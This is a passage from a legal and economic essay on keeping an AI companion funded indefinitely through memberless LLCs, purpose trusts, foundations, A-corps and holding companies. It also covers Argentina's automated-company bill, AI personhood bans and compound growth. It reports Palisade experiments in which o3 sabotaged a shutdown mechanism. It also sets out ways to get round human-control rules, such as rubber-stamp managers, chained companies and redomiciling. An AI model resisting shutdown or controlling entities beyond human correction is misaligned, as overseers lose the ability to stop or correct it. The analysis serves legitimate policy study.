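Bayern adds that founders could disobey a court that rejected all these techniques. Since operating agreements are private, someone could name a false member or rewrite the documents before a hearing. Bayern may be right that the law would be hard to enforce, but the tactic is of little use to a founder who wants her plan to last, because a fund that depends on a lie could collapse whenever a bank, a creditor or a court examined it closely.

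### Why one permissive state could be enough

A founder who lives in a state hostile to memberless companies could form hers in another state. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal organisation, wherever it does business. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), holding that only the law of the state of incorporation determines a corporation's internal affairs. Bayern infers that if the courts of a single state accepted memberless companies, other states would almost certainly recognise them under current law.

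An LLC's founder has a firmer basis for choosing a state than a perpetual trust's founder does, because an LLC's home state is publicly recorded and does not depend on where its managers or property are.

The doctrine covers only internal matters, such as who belongs to the company and how it makes decisions. It would not exempt the company from another state's taxes, licensing rules or accident law. If the founder formed the LLC in Virginia and kept its servers in Texas, a Texas court would probably apply Virginia law to decide whether the LLC could exist without members, but Texas could still regulate the data centre.

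### Switzerland, Germany and Britain

The technique is hard to use outside the United States. Daniel Häusermann, a company lawyer at the University of St. Gallen who co-wrote *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, analysed Swiss law in a paper of his own. Swiss law requires every private company or foundation to have a supreme governing body made up of human beings. A Swiss corporation also cannot own all its own shares, and its subsidiary cannot hold all of them either, which rules out circular ownership.

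A Swiss director could let software make the decisions in practice. But a court might not treat this as lawful delegation, and the director would then be liable for the software's decisions as if he had made them himself. A shareholder could promise to cover his losses, but then the company would have both a human director and a shareholder.

The Swiss foundation looks more promising, because it never has members. It is a fund dedicated to a purpose, and the law treats it as a legal person. The federal authorities require at least three trustees, all human, and most foundations remain under permanent government supervision. An AI system that provided a free service to the public could probably serve as the purpose. If the foundation existed only to keep the system running, Bayern and colleagues think the authorities might reject it for lack of beneficiaries, even though Swiss law tolerates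 eccentric purposes. The founder would do better to dedicate the foundation to the people who talk to her companion. Like a Scottish purpose trust, it would then give her AI system a lasting legal structure with supervision.

German lawyers have argued since 1915 about the *Keinmann-GmbH*, a limited company that has lost its last member, for instance by inheriting its own shares. Most now accept that one can exist, but only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of the main objections is that it has nobody to make decisions. Bayern and his co-authors reply that software could now make them, though German law still requires a human director.

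In Britain a company also needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership does not. It must have two members, and both can be companies. If both resigned at once, no rule would automatically end the partnership. It would still be unstable, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and no member would remain to approve the accounts it must file, so the registrar could eventually strike it off. In 2017 the paper reported no known litigation over the British versions and described keeping two corporate members as safer.

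### Outright ownership and the rule against perpetuities

If the founder's company survives her departure, the rule against perpetuities does not apply to the $10 million she transfers to it. The company owns the money outright from the day of the transfer, so its interest has vested and no future interest exists.

A family trust needs future interests because people die, so a settlor who wants her great-grandchildren to benefit must create rights for people who are not yet born. A company can hold the same property in 2326 that it received in 2026 without any transfer, since it is still the same legal person. The uniform act gives an LLC perpetual duration, meaning no fixed end date, although events such as an unpaid fee can still end it. Ordinary companies with human owners have always been able to hold property for centuries this way, because a company keeps title to its factory when its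 shares change hands.

Because there is no trust, the company would also avoid the time limits on purpose trusts and a court's power to remove excess money from them. The $150,000 a year left after the server bill would belong to the company like any other income.

The founder could accidentally make Gray's rule apply again by directing that the property pass to her descendants when the system shuts down. To avoid the rule, she must give the company everything unconditionally.

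The founder would also have to give up her own right to payments. This financial interest is separate from membership, as in a North Carolina statute that Bayern cites. If she resigned but kept the interest, she could leave it to her children, who might then claim a share of whatever the company paid out.

### Who could complain if the software misused the money

Suppose that in 2040 a salesman persuades the AI system to spend $3 million of the company's money on worthless software. The company has a fraud claim against him, but under the operating agreement the system decides whether to sue. If the system still believes the salesman, or if the damage has left it unable to judge, nobody will bring the claim.

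A member of an ordinary LLC who had lost money could take action, as could the enforcer of a purpose trust. A member could also ask a court to dissolve the company if its managers had acted fraudulently. Here the founder has resigned, so there is no member to do either. A hosting provider would have no complaint until its bill went unpaid. The state could act if the company broke the law or stopped filing reports, but it does not normally intervene over a bad purchase.

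The purchase may even be hard to call misuse. If the agreement treats whatever the system decides as the company's own act, spending the $3 million complied with it. The founder could set limits, such as a ban on spending more than 5 per cent of the fund in a year. A bank or a court could check spending against a limit, but the limit would still need a person with the right to enforce it.

Bayern argues that a robot's company would be hard to stop because it is unclear who would have standing to challenge it. The same difficulty leaves the founder's AI system exposed, since fewer people can step in to rescue the company when something goes wrong.

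She could name an outsider in the operating agreement, perhaps a law firm, with a contractual right to inspect the accounts and replace a system that had failed. The outsider could then do much of what an enforcer does. But a law firm that can replace a failing system may also be able to replace a working one, and the founder would have to trust the firm and all its successors not to do so.

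## Laws that permit or forbid companies run by software

The founder's memberless company depends on LLC statutes whose drafters probably didn't have software in mind. Some lawmakers have since addressed software directly. Wyoming lets code manage a company that has members, Argentina's government has proposed companies that need no employees, and three American states refuse to treat an AI system as a legal person.

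### Wyoming's companies run partly by code

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions through software on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. Members usually vote with digital tokens. Programs called smart contracts then carry out the result automatically, for instance by sending a payment. If a DAO has no legal form, a court may treat it as a partnership and hold each member liable for its debts.

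In 2021, Wyoming let decentralized autonomous organizations register as a special type of LLC. The original statute allowed an algorithm to manage the company, but it required the company to have at least one member and smart contracts that could be updated. It also required the company to dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no action for a year.

The founder therefore could not use this law to start a company that belonged to nobody. She could become its member and then resign, but Wyoming's ordinary LLC law governs whatever the DAO statute does not cover, so her resignation would raise much the same dispute as it would elsewhere. A Wyoming law passed in 2024 for nonprofit groups of this kind suits her even less because it requires at least 100 members.

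The rule on updating requires only that someone or something can change the contracts. This appears to guard against code that nobody can correct, but it does not reserve the power to make changes for a human. If the founder gave that power to her AI system, the company would still comply, and the system could rewrite the rules that bind it.

The rule on inactivity is more useful. A fund that pays a server bill every month is presumably taking action, so the rule would not dissolve it while the system works. If the system broke down and nobody replaced it, the company would dissolve after a year instead of holding its money indefinitely. An ordinary memberless LLC has no such rule unless its founder writes one into the operating agreement.

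### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026 Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the country's company law. The bill would recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) and create the "automated company", which does business through algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. Milei presented the plan as a law for "non-human corporations".

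The bill would require an automated company to have a human administrator to oversee its operations, according to a July 2026 Reuters report carried by CNA. Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would still have to supervise the outcome. The company would be liable for any damage its AI systems caused.

Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text differently, concluding that it would even have let AI agents replace humans on company boards, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. Both readings concern who administers the company. Requiring a human administrator would not require a human owner, so it would not by itself give any human a claim on the company's profits.

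The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that giving AI too much power could make companies less accountable. Daniel Bensusán, vice-president of the Senate committee examining the bill, similarly objected in La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026) that if an AI company harmed someone, nobody would answer for it.

A company run by software would be legally liable for damage it causes, but only up to what it owns, and like any limited company it could cause more damage than it can pay for. In *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, published in El Mostrador, the lawyer Pablo Serdán explains that a court can normally hold the people behind a company liable if they acted intentionally. He thinks intent would be hard to prove when an algorithm made the decision, even if the company had registered a responsible human. The Buenos Aires researchers add that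 people far removed from the consequences may have less reason to supervise the system.

The bill draws on an academic proposal by Emiliano Kargieman, chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic. His version included supervisory bodies, insurance, a committee of humans who would share liability, and a switch to turn the system off. Another critic, the AI specialist Maximiliano Firtman, told the news agency EFE, in a report that El Mostrador published, that the bill does not specify these safeguards. Oscar Soria, co-founder of a governance think tank, called it dangerous to give legal personality to an autonomous AI. This misdescribes the bill, since the company, not the AI system, would be the legal person. His description would be more accurate in practice if no human exercised real control.

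The government replied that it was "proposing something innovative" to attract automated companies and investors to Argentina, and that no company or investment commitment was connected with the bill. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, pointed out that partly automated businesses already exist, such as supermarkets without cashiers. These replies explain why Argentina might want the law, but they do not address harm that exceeds a company's assets.

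The governing party gave a more substantial answer in August, when Patricia Bullrich, its leader in the Senate, announced that automated companies would have to have a responsible person, either a human or a legal person. According to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), this rules out a company with no human participation. That follows only if the chain of responsibility must end with a human. Otherwise the founder could make a second company responsible for the first and have her AI system direct both, much as Bayern proposes with two LLCs that own each other. Bullrich also spoke of "physical" persons, meaning human beings, so the effect would depend heavily on the final wording. A separate bill published by the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, would settle this by requiring at least one responsible human in every company structure.

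None of this is law yet. In August, Ybarra's *Senado* (2026) reported that the governing party had revived a stalled committee debate. The bill was still in committee in late September, and Congress's ordinary session ended on 30 November. Milei called an extraordinary session for December, but his decree limits both chambers to eleven subjects, listed in Ámbito's *El Gobierno confirmó el llamado a sesiones extraordinarias* (2026). Company law is not among them, so the bill will have to wait until 2027 unless he extends the agenda.

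### Companies that AI systems run and humans own

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, told Reuters that Argentina could gain a "huge competitive advantage" by welcoming AI businesses. He also suggested that the bill should give AI agents a digital ID for their dealings with people and companies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a form of company built around such an ID, called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp.

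They start from the difficulty of telling which AI system did something. In their example, a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems built by other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which agent decided to use that connection.

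Arbel and colleagues divide this difficulty into two problems, which they call thin and thick identity. Thin identity connects an AI system's action to a human who may be liable for it. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents by their goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that caused the harm. They compare the second problem to dealing with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for what Betty does, and Betty does not care what happens to Anna, no punishment will deter Betty.

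An A-corp would own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, like any company. It would also have a secure digital certificate, which an AI system would have to present to borrow money, sign a contract or dispose of the company's assets. Without the certificate, the act would not legally count as the company's. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then grant narrower permissions to other systems. Because the law would require identifiable human owners, any certified action would be traceable to a person, who could be liable for harm she could reasonably have prevented.

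Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone designing it. An AI system needs money, energy and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp owns these resources. A manager that shares control with a system whose goals differ from its own may lose the resources, so it has a reason to check other systems carefully before granting them permissions. A-corps that check badly are expected to waste their assets and fail. The survivors would each pursue a consistent set of goals, and the threat of losing money in court would deter them from causing harm.

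This argument depends heavily on competition. A business that wastes money loses customers to better-run rivals. The founder's fund gets its income from investments and need not sell anything, so it could be badly run for decades before the money ran out. The incentive to protect assets is also an incentive to accumulate them, since a larger reserve makes any long-term goal easier to reach. An A-corp could therefore make the founder's fund easier to sue without keeping it small.

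The requirement for human owners would limit the fund more. If ownership carried its usual powers, the founder's heirs could replace the AI manager or take the profits. The founder might try to prevent this by having a purpose trust own the A-corp. The trustee would be an identifiable human who held title to the shares, but no human would benefit from them. This would satisfy the requirement only if the law defined an owner by title rather than by benefit. A trustee might be enough under a law meant only to ensure that there is someone to sue, but a law meant to keep wealth in human hands would have to require an owner who is entitled to the benefit.

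How an AI system treats its copies also matters to the founder, who wants to preserve one particular companion. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. The experiments used artificial tasks, so they don't show how a companion would manage a budget, but they give a founder a reason not to assume that a system controlling the money for its own servers would be indifferent to being switched off.

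### AI companies under human holding companies

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that an AI system act through an operating company limited to a stated purpose. A holding company under human control would own the operating company, bear ultimate liability and be able to reverse the arrangement. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

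The proposal rests on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not justify delaying action to prevent serious harm. Brensing thinks we cannot currently determine whether an AI system is conscious, so he separates moral status from legal agency, as the law already does with animals and companies. A legislature could give an AI system limited legal capacities, and later withdraw them, without first deciding whether it can suffer.

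After the founder's death, whoever controlled the holding company could keep her AI system running, but could also close the operating company or take the $150,000 a year left after the server bill. The fund would remain devoted to the system only as long as living people agreed to it.

That consent could become a formality. Brensing criticises current liability rules because they will assign responsibility to humans who no longer make the decisions. The same could happen in his holding company if its directors approved whatever the AI system recommended. The directors would still have the power to intervene, whereas a memberless company has no members who could do so. But if nobody had used that power for fifty years, the directors might find it difficult to use competently when something went wrong.

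This structure is also in some tension with Brensing's aims. He argues that if AI systems turn out to have interests, humans should cooperate with them fairly instead of controlling them unilaterally, but the humans in the holding company could always end the arrangement. He expects the systems to gain freedom as trust grows, which leaves open how much of their own money they should eventually control.

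### The bans on AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah all ban legal personhood for AI, but they word their bans differently. Idaho's 2022 statute provides that artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded artificial intelligence from its general definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" an AI system.

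These laws also cover things like animals and natural features, so legislators may have been thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals as about software.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them legal personhood. It would also bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors, officers or managers.

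A law denying legal personhood to AI systems would have little effect on a purpose trust, because the trustee holds legal title to the property and the AI system is only what the trust maintains. Similarly, every American state allows trusts for the care of animals, including the states that refuse to make animals legal persons.

Bans on AI personhood could defeat a gift that an AI system is to receive once the law recognises it as a person. In Idaho or Utah, that condition cannot be met while the current statute is in force, although a later legislature could repeal it.

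### Whether a ban reaches a company that follows software

Suppose the founder's LLC has the $10 million and an operating agreement that adopts her AI system's decisions. The company became a legal person when the state accepted its registration, just as it would have if a human ran it. The software gains no rights by making the company's decisions. If the company replaced the system, it would still own the money.

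On the ordinary meaning of the words, a ban on AI personhood does not apply to a company run by software. North Dakota's definition of a person is particularly hard to read any other way, because it includes organisations and excludes artificial intelligence. Utah's legislature passed a statute recognising decentralised autonomous organisations in 2023, a year before it banned AI personhood, so it evidently saw no contradiction between letting code help run a company and denying the code personhood.

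The best argument for a wider reading relies on the word "recognize" in Utah's law. If an agreement treats every decision a program makes as the company's own act, a judge might say that enforcing it amounts to recognising the program as a person under another name. This argument would be weak against a company with human members, who own it and can change the agreement, but it is stronger against a memberless company, where removing the software would leave nobody to make decisions.

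But the judge would then need a test for how much control is too much. A bank may let a program make thousands of trades a day without human approval, and nobody thinks enforcing those trades makes the program a person. The judge could say that the bank has directors who can stop the program. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on human supervision, which the bans do not require, so a court that read in such a requirement would be making new company law.

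Ohio's bill comes closer because it would prevent the founder from appointing her AI system as manager of an Ohio LLC. She could instead appoint a human manager and require him to follow the system's output, as Murphy suggests for an LLC that acts as trustee. The ban on AI managers might not apply then, because a human would hold the office. A ban on AI systems owning property would not affect the company's title to the $10 million.

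A law meant to stop software from running a company would have to regulate the company, for instance by requiring a human who can overrule the software and cannot sign that power away. Requiring a human director may not be enough if the director can promise in advance never to disagree with the software.

### Why one state's ban may fail

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor whose warning Bayern mentions, thinks that even a well-written ban would be very hard to enforce. His *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) examines companies and other legal entities that have no human controller. He expects them to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over human-controlled ones. Brensing summarises LoPucki's other concerns as the evasion of responsibility and the weakening of democratic control.

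LoPucki argues that algorithms can lawfully control most types of legal entity in most countries, not only American LLCs. An entity can also move easily from one legal system to another, and governments, especially in the United States, often do not know who controls the entities they register. Each of these would give a founder a way around a ban.

If Ohio required every LLC to have a human manager with real power over its software, a founder could avoid the requirement by using a type of entity the law did not cover. She could also convert her Ohio LLC into a Virginia one by filing documents, without moving any servers. Under the internal affairs doctrine, Ohio would normally accept Virginia's rules on the LLC's management. Or she could stay in Ohio and name a manager who approved all of the software's decisions. Operating agreements are private, so the state might never find out.

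LoPucki adds that governments compete for company registrations, which bring in fees and work for local lawyers. A government that enforces a strict rule may lose the business to one that does not. The spread of perpetual trusts from one state to the next supports his argument. Argentina's government reasons similarly when it speaks of becoming an attractive jurisdiction for automated companies.

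However, governments compete for this kind of business only when there is demand for it. Perpetual trusts spread after the 1986 tax gave many rich families a reason to want one. Memberless companies offer no comparable advantage to a large group of people today. CNA quotes an Argentine corporate lawyer who had received more than a dozen inquiries about the bill, which is evidence of some interest but not of strong demand. If AI systems began to earn large sums without human help, governments would have much more to gain by registering the companies those systems run.

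Lawmakers have taken some steps to address hidden control since LoPucki wrote. Brensing points to American and European rules on disclosing who owns a company, and to the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight. He considers these a partial answer and finds that no jurisdiction has passed a law specifically to govern algorithms forming entities. The American disclosure rules have since become weaker, because in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners under the federal law.

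Argentina provides better evidence against the idea that competition always removes restrictions. Its government openly tried to attract automated companies, but its own senators proposed stricter rules on responsibility after critics objected. The senators may have judged that businesses want predictable law more than freedom from human administrators. Even if Argentina adopted such rules, another country could still offer companies without them.

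LoPucki may also underestimate what a government can do about activity within its borders. Ohio might not be able to decide who manages a Virginia company, but it could require anyone operating a data centre in Ohio to name a human with the authority to shut it down. To avoid that rule, the company would have to move its servers, not just its registration.

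## Compound growth and the rules against accumulation

A fund that spends its whole return every year is no larger after 300 years than after ten. If the founder's trustee did this, her $10 million would still be worth $10 million in today's money in 2326, while the economy would probably have grown many times over. How long a fund may last is important only if it reinvests some of its return after costs.

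### A fund's share of total wealth

A simple formula gives the share of total wealth that a fund holds after t years:

share(t) = share(0) × ((1 + r − s) / (1 + g))^t

Here r is the fund's yearly return, s is the part of the fund spent or paid in tax each year, and g is the growth rate of the economy. The formula assumes that total wealth grows as fast as the economy, and all three rates exclude inflation. The fund's share of total wealth rises when r − s is greater than g and falls when it is smaller. In an economy growing at 2 per cent, a fund that spends its whole return loses about six-sevenths of its share in a century.

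If the $10 million instead grows by 4 per cent a year after all costs, it will be about 2.3 times as large after 21 years, 34 times after 90 and 135 times after 125, the periods used in various perpetuity laws. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, the fund's share of it rises about sevenfold in a century. Both growth rates are illustrative.

The founder's own fund would grow more slowly at first, because its 4 per cent return has to cover the server bill. Paying $250,000 a year for ever uses the return on $6.25 million of the capital, so only the other $3.75 million compounds at the full 4 per cent.

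| Years | $10 million growing at 4 per cent after all costs | $10 million earning 4 per cent and paying the server bill |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | $23 million | $15 million |
| 90 | $341 million | $134 million |
| 125 | $1.35 billion | $511 million |

For its first 13 years, the fund that pays the server bill grows more slowly than an economy growing at 2 per cent a year, and it takes about 27 years to regain its original share of that economy. A purpose trust that had to end after 21 years would therefore finish with a slightly smaller share than it began with. Without a time limit, the share would be about 2.7 times the original after a century.

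Even the faster fund would take centuries to become important to the world economy. If the world's total wealth were $500 trillion today, a $10 million fund that grew at 4 per cent a year while the economy grew at 2 per cent would need about 680 years to own 1 per cent of all wealth.

A fund with higher returns takes less time to grow large. At 20 per cent a year after costs, it grows to about 46 times its original size in 21 years, more than it would in 90 years at 4 per cent. A period based on human lifetimes does little to restrain a fund growing that fast.

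The fund's share of total wealth might rise much less than its size, since other people's money could be growing quickly too. If the whole economy grew at 18 per cent a year, the fund's share would rise by only about 40 per cent in those 21 years. A fund's share rises only if it earns a higher return than other owners do or spends less of what it earns.

### Chips wear out

A stock of chips does not compound in this way. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI systems, lose 30 per cent of their value a year, according to 2020 research by Ostrouchov and colleagues, cited in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). The usual rule of thumb for equipment in general was 5 to 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, $10 million of chips would be worth about $1.7 million after five years and less than $6,000 after 21.

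The 2020 figure predates the surge in demand for AI chips, so it may not describe today's market well. But Trammell and Patel expect equipment to lose value faster in future, because faster technological progress makes old machines obsolete sooner.

A trustee would have to spend about $300,000 a year on replacements to maintain $1 million worth of chips, before paying for electricity. Customer revenue from the chips could cover this if it were high enough. Otherwise the money has to come from investments that grow, such as shares. A fund that held shares and rented processors as needed could gain access to a growing fraction of the world's computing power while owning almost no hardware. A regulator who counted only the fund's chips would therefore miss most of the computing power available to it.

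### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a rich English merchant, alarmed Parliament with a plan for compound growth. When he died in 1797, his will left most of his estate, about £600,000, to trustees who were to reinvest all the income until the last of nine living male descendants had died. The fund would then go to his oldest male descendant, so those nine could never receive it.

One well-known estimate put the final sum between £19 million and £38.4 million, as Sitkoff (2005) recounts in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*. People feared that private fortunes this large could compromise the nation's economic independence or even threaten the power of the Crown, according to the Ministry of Justice's notes on the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*. In 1849 a Pennsylvania judge worried that such a trust might "draw into its vortex all the property in the state."

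The family challenged the will and lost. The House of Lords held in 1805 that trustees could accumulate income for as long as the law let a settlor postpone vesting. By then Parliament had passed the Accumulations Act 1800 to stop anyone from copying Thellusson, but the Act did not apply to his will.

When the trust ended in 1856, it had produced less than £1 million, which is growth of under 0.9 per cent a year. Sitkoff points to the fees and commissions that a trust pays, especially one under a court's supervision, and to legal rules that long encouraged trustees to buy bonds and mortgages. In the formula, the fees raise s and the cautious investments lower r.

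A trust that earns only an average return still gains on other owners if it reinvests nearly all of that return while they spend part of theirs. Sitkoff is therefore too strict in arguing that a trust can amass disproportionate wealth only if its investments outperform all others, which he considers nearly impossible. Thellusson's plan failed because costs and poor investments used up the advantage of reinvesting, and a cheaper fund that tracked the stock market might keep it.

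### Franklin's loans to young tradesmen

Benjamin Franklin left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each when he died in 1790. Franklin's *Codicil to his Will*, written the year before, required each city to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to married tradesmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship. A borrower needed two respectable citizens to guarantee the loan and had to repay a tenth of it each year.

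Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, when it would reach £4,061,000. His arithmetic is right for an uninterrupted return of 5 per cent a year.

The two funds together held $6.5 million in 1991, against a forecast that *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) puts at $36 million. Two centuries of inflation make the real shortfall larger. Boston did better than Philadelphia, with about $4.5 million against $520,000 according to *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990), though the usual figure for Philadelphia is about $2 million. Woltman's lower number may be the city's portion alone, since Franklin left roughly a quarter of the final sum to the city and the rest to the state. The Franklin Institute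 museum alone received $850,000, according to its *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story*.

Yenawine found that the managers in both cities had failed to keep the money out on loan and that courts had to step in to stop abuses. Franklin had hoped that public-spirited citizens would run the scheme without pay and never leave the money idle. He admitted that he might be flattering himself with "a vain fancy".

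An AI system might manage such a fund more diligently than a succession of unpaid volunteers, so Franklin's result is weaker evidence against a fund run by software than against one run by people. A fund run by software would still need borrowers to repay their loans and later generations to leave the plan alone.

### Holdeen's plan to replace taxes

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, believed that governments could fund themselves with income from endowments instead of taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he created five trusts for the state of Pennsylvania, to last between 500 and 1,000 years. Under the first trust, the Unitarian Universalist Association, a religious charity, would receive 1/500 of the income in the first year, 2/500 in the second, and so on. The trustees would reinvest the rest until 2444 and then pay everything to the state.

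By one estimate, the modest original sums had grown to more than $12 million by the time the trustees asked a Philadelphia court whether the plan was lawful. The court held that it was unreasonable for so much income to go unspent for centuries. In *Trust of Holdeen* (1979), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania agreed that the instructions to accumulate had been void from the start. It had already rejected a 400-year accumulation for charity in 1964. The trusts survived, but all their income, including what the trustees had already saved, went to the charity, because Holdeen had named it to receive anything they could not lawfully accumulate.

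Even if the courts had allowed the plan, compound growth might not have produced enough to fund Pennsylvania's budget. At a 4 per cent return and 2 per cent economic growth, the first trust's share of the economy would rise about elevenfold in 250 years. It would then fall almost to its starting level by 2444, because the trustees would have to pay the charity a larger fraction of the income every year. The founder's fund has no charity to pay, so nothing comparable would slow its growth.

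The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania remarked that Holdeen's trustees had accumulated income for so long only because no interested party had brought the matter to court. A fund that supports an AI system might have no interested party except the founder's heirs, who may not know the fund exists.

### What accumulation rules forbid, and where they survive

When a trustee reaches the limit on accumulation, the trust continues and keeps the capital already built up. The Act of 1800 let a settlor choose one of four periods: the settlor's own life, 21 years from the settlor's death, the childhood of anyone alive or conceived at that death, or the childhood of anyone who would be entitled to the income as an adult. Parliament added two similar periods in 1964. Once the period ended, the income went to whoever would have received it if the settlor had not ordered accumulation.

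Keeping a reserve is different from accumulating income. The Ministry of Justice describes "administrative retention" as holding income back temporarily in case of a future shortfall, without adding it to the capital. A trustee who saved for three years to replace worn-out chips would probably be doing this. It would be harder to persuade a judge that saving for a century, in case chips became expensive, was temporary.

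England and Wales abolished the limits on accumulation for most new trusts from 6 April 2010, under section 13 of the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*. Charitable trusts still have a limit of 21 years, unless the settlor chose to let accumulation run until his or her death. Charities are treated more strictly because they can last for ever, whereas the Ministry of Justice expected the perpetuity period to limit accumulation in other trusts. That expectation is sound for a family trust, in which somebody must become entitled to the money within 125 years, but less secure for a fund that nobody will ever be entitled to. Even the old English rule did not apply to trusts that companies created, a gap that would suit an AI-run business.

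The *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024* also repeals limits on accumulation, but it does not let every trust last indefinitely. Its *Explanatory Notes* describe an exception for public trusts that are not charitable, which could matter if the founder dedicated her fund to everyone who talks to her AI system. In June 2026 the official text of the Act still marked some trust provisions as prospective, meaning not yet in force, so she would need to check whether the repeal had taken effect.

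Several American states copied the Act of 1800, and New York adopted a stricter version. Most later relaxed their rules. In *Gertman v. Burdick* (1941), a federal appeals court in Washington held that American common law allows accumulation for as long as the perpetuity period. When Sitkoff wrote, state statutes on accumulation typically set the same limit, as those in California, New York and Pennsylvania did.

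Because of this link, courts in states that have abolished the perpetuity period may have to decide whether trustees can now accumulate income without limit, or whether the old common-law period of lives in being plus 21 years still applies to accumulation. Sneddon (2001), in *The Sleeper Has Awakened*, called the accumulation rule a stumbling block for perpetual trusts, relying on a decision of Maine's highest court, *White v. Fleet Bank of Maine*. A founder who chose a state only because it had repealed Gray's rule might find that the law still limits how long her perpetual trust can accumulate income.

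Some ambitious plans fail for other reasons. In *Marsh v. The Frost National Bank* (2004), a man had asked for his money to accumulate for 346 years so that every adult American could have a million-dollar trust fund. A Texas court held that this was not a charitable purpose, so the rule against perpetuities voided the gift. Sitkoff adds that the plan would have failed even in a state without that rule, because it had no identifiable beneficiary.

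### Capital after full automation

Thellusson's and Franklin's plans both failed in economies that needed human workers. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines could do all the work, interest rates would probably be many times higher than 5 per cent.

They begin with the economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless redistribution or shocks such as wars intervene. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when rich people bought more equipment, the return on it fell and wages rose. In developed countries, the owners of capital have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of all income. But robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were. Accumulating more capital would no longer lower returns and raise wages, and nearly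 all income would eventually go to the owners.

Under those conditions, the people who save the largest part of their returns would grow steadily richer relative to everyone else. Heirs have often spent down family fortunes, and Trammell and Patel expect such spending to become the only limit on how large a fortune can grow and how long it can last. They predict that more and more income will go to trusts and foundations that commit to spending slowly. American foundations must generally spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. At a 20 per cent return, one that spent exactly 5 per cent would still grow almost nineteenfold in 21 years.

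A fund for an AI system would have no heirs to spend its money, and an AI manager might find it easier than a person would to commit to saving. But the fund's small size would be a serious disadvantage. Trammell and Patel expect large investors to keep earning more than small ones, partly because fast-growing private companies are often closed to the public. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent by the time they wrote. Trammell and Patel advise small investors who want to catch up to take unusual risks, and warn that most who try will go bust. A trustee whose duty is to keep one system running could hardly take such risks.

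In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes the claim that workers' share of income will fall to zero. He also finds it easy to lose track of the separate assumptions in the essay he is answering, which include how readily machines replace people and how fast equipment wears out. The faster it wears out, the less an owner can save. If chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year, much of the income they earn only pays for their replacements. In a separate reply, *Dos Capital*, thezvi complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd.

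A reader commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay rejects the assumption that humans will keep owning the capital. The reader cites an argument by a writer called Beren that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, which AI systems will understand better than human investors, and concludes that the human share will fall to roughly nothing. But investing well does not by itself make an AI system an owner, because a system that picks winning companies for a client makes the client richer. The conclusion would follow more easily if the successful investors were memberless companies or purpose trusts, whose gains belong to no human.

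The effect of a time limit on such a fund also depends on when high returns arrive. Trammell and Patel cite a survey by Grace and colleagues of 2,778 AI researchers. The researchers' combined answers gave a 25 per cent chance that machines could do all human work by 2058, with a median date just after 2100. On that forecast, a trust that ran from 2026 to 2047 would probably miss the high returns, while one that lasted until 2151 could earn them for fifty years. But the researchers answered in 2023, before several years of rapid progress, and if full automation came in the 2030s, even a 21-year trust could grow enormously.

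## Whether perpetuity limits would cap AI resources

A fund needs time to compound, so it is natural to expect a law that limits time to limit the fund as well. That expectation depends on five premises:

1. The AI system's resources come to it through a trust, or through some other future interest in property.
2. The law that governs the trust still limits vesting, duration or accumulation.
3. Nobody can move the property to a new vehicle or restart the period.
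4. The period ends on a date that does not depend on how long the AI system keeps running.
5. When the period ends, the property returns to human use.

All five premises can be true together. If the founder leaves her $10 million to a purpose trust in a state with a 21-year limit, and gives whatever remains in 2047 to her descendants, the law caps what her AI system can have. But the argument fails if any premise is false, and a founder who wants to avoid a cap can make several of them false by choosing a different state or vehicle.

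### Three vehicles and three limits

| Vehicle | Limit on vesting | Limit on duration | Limit on accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
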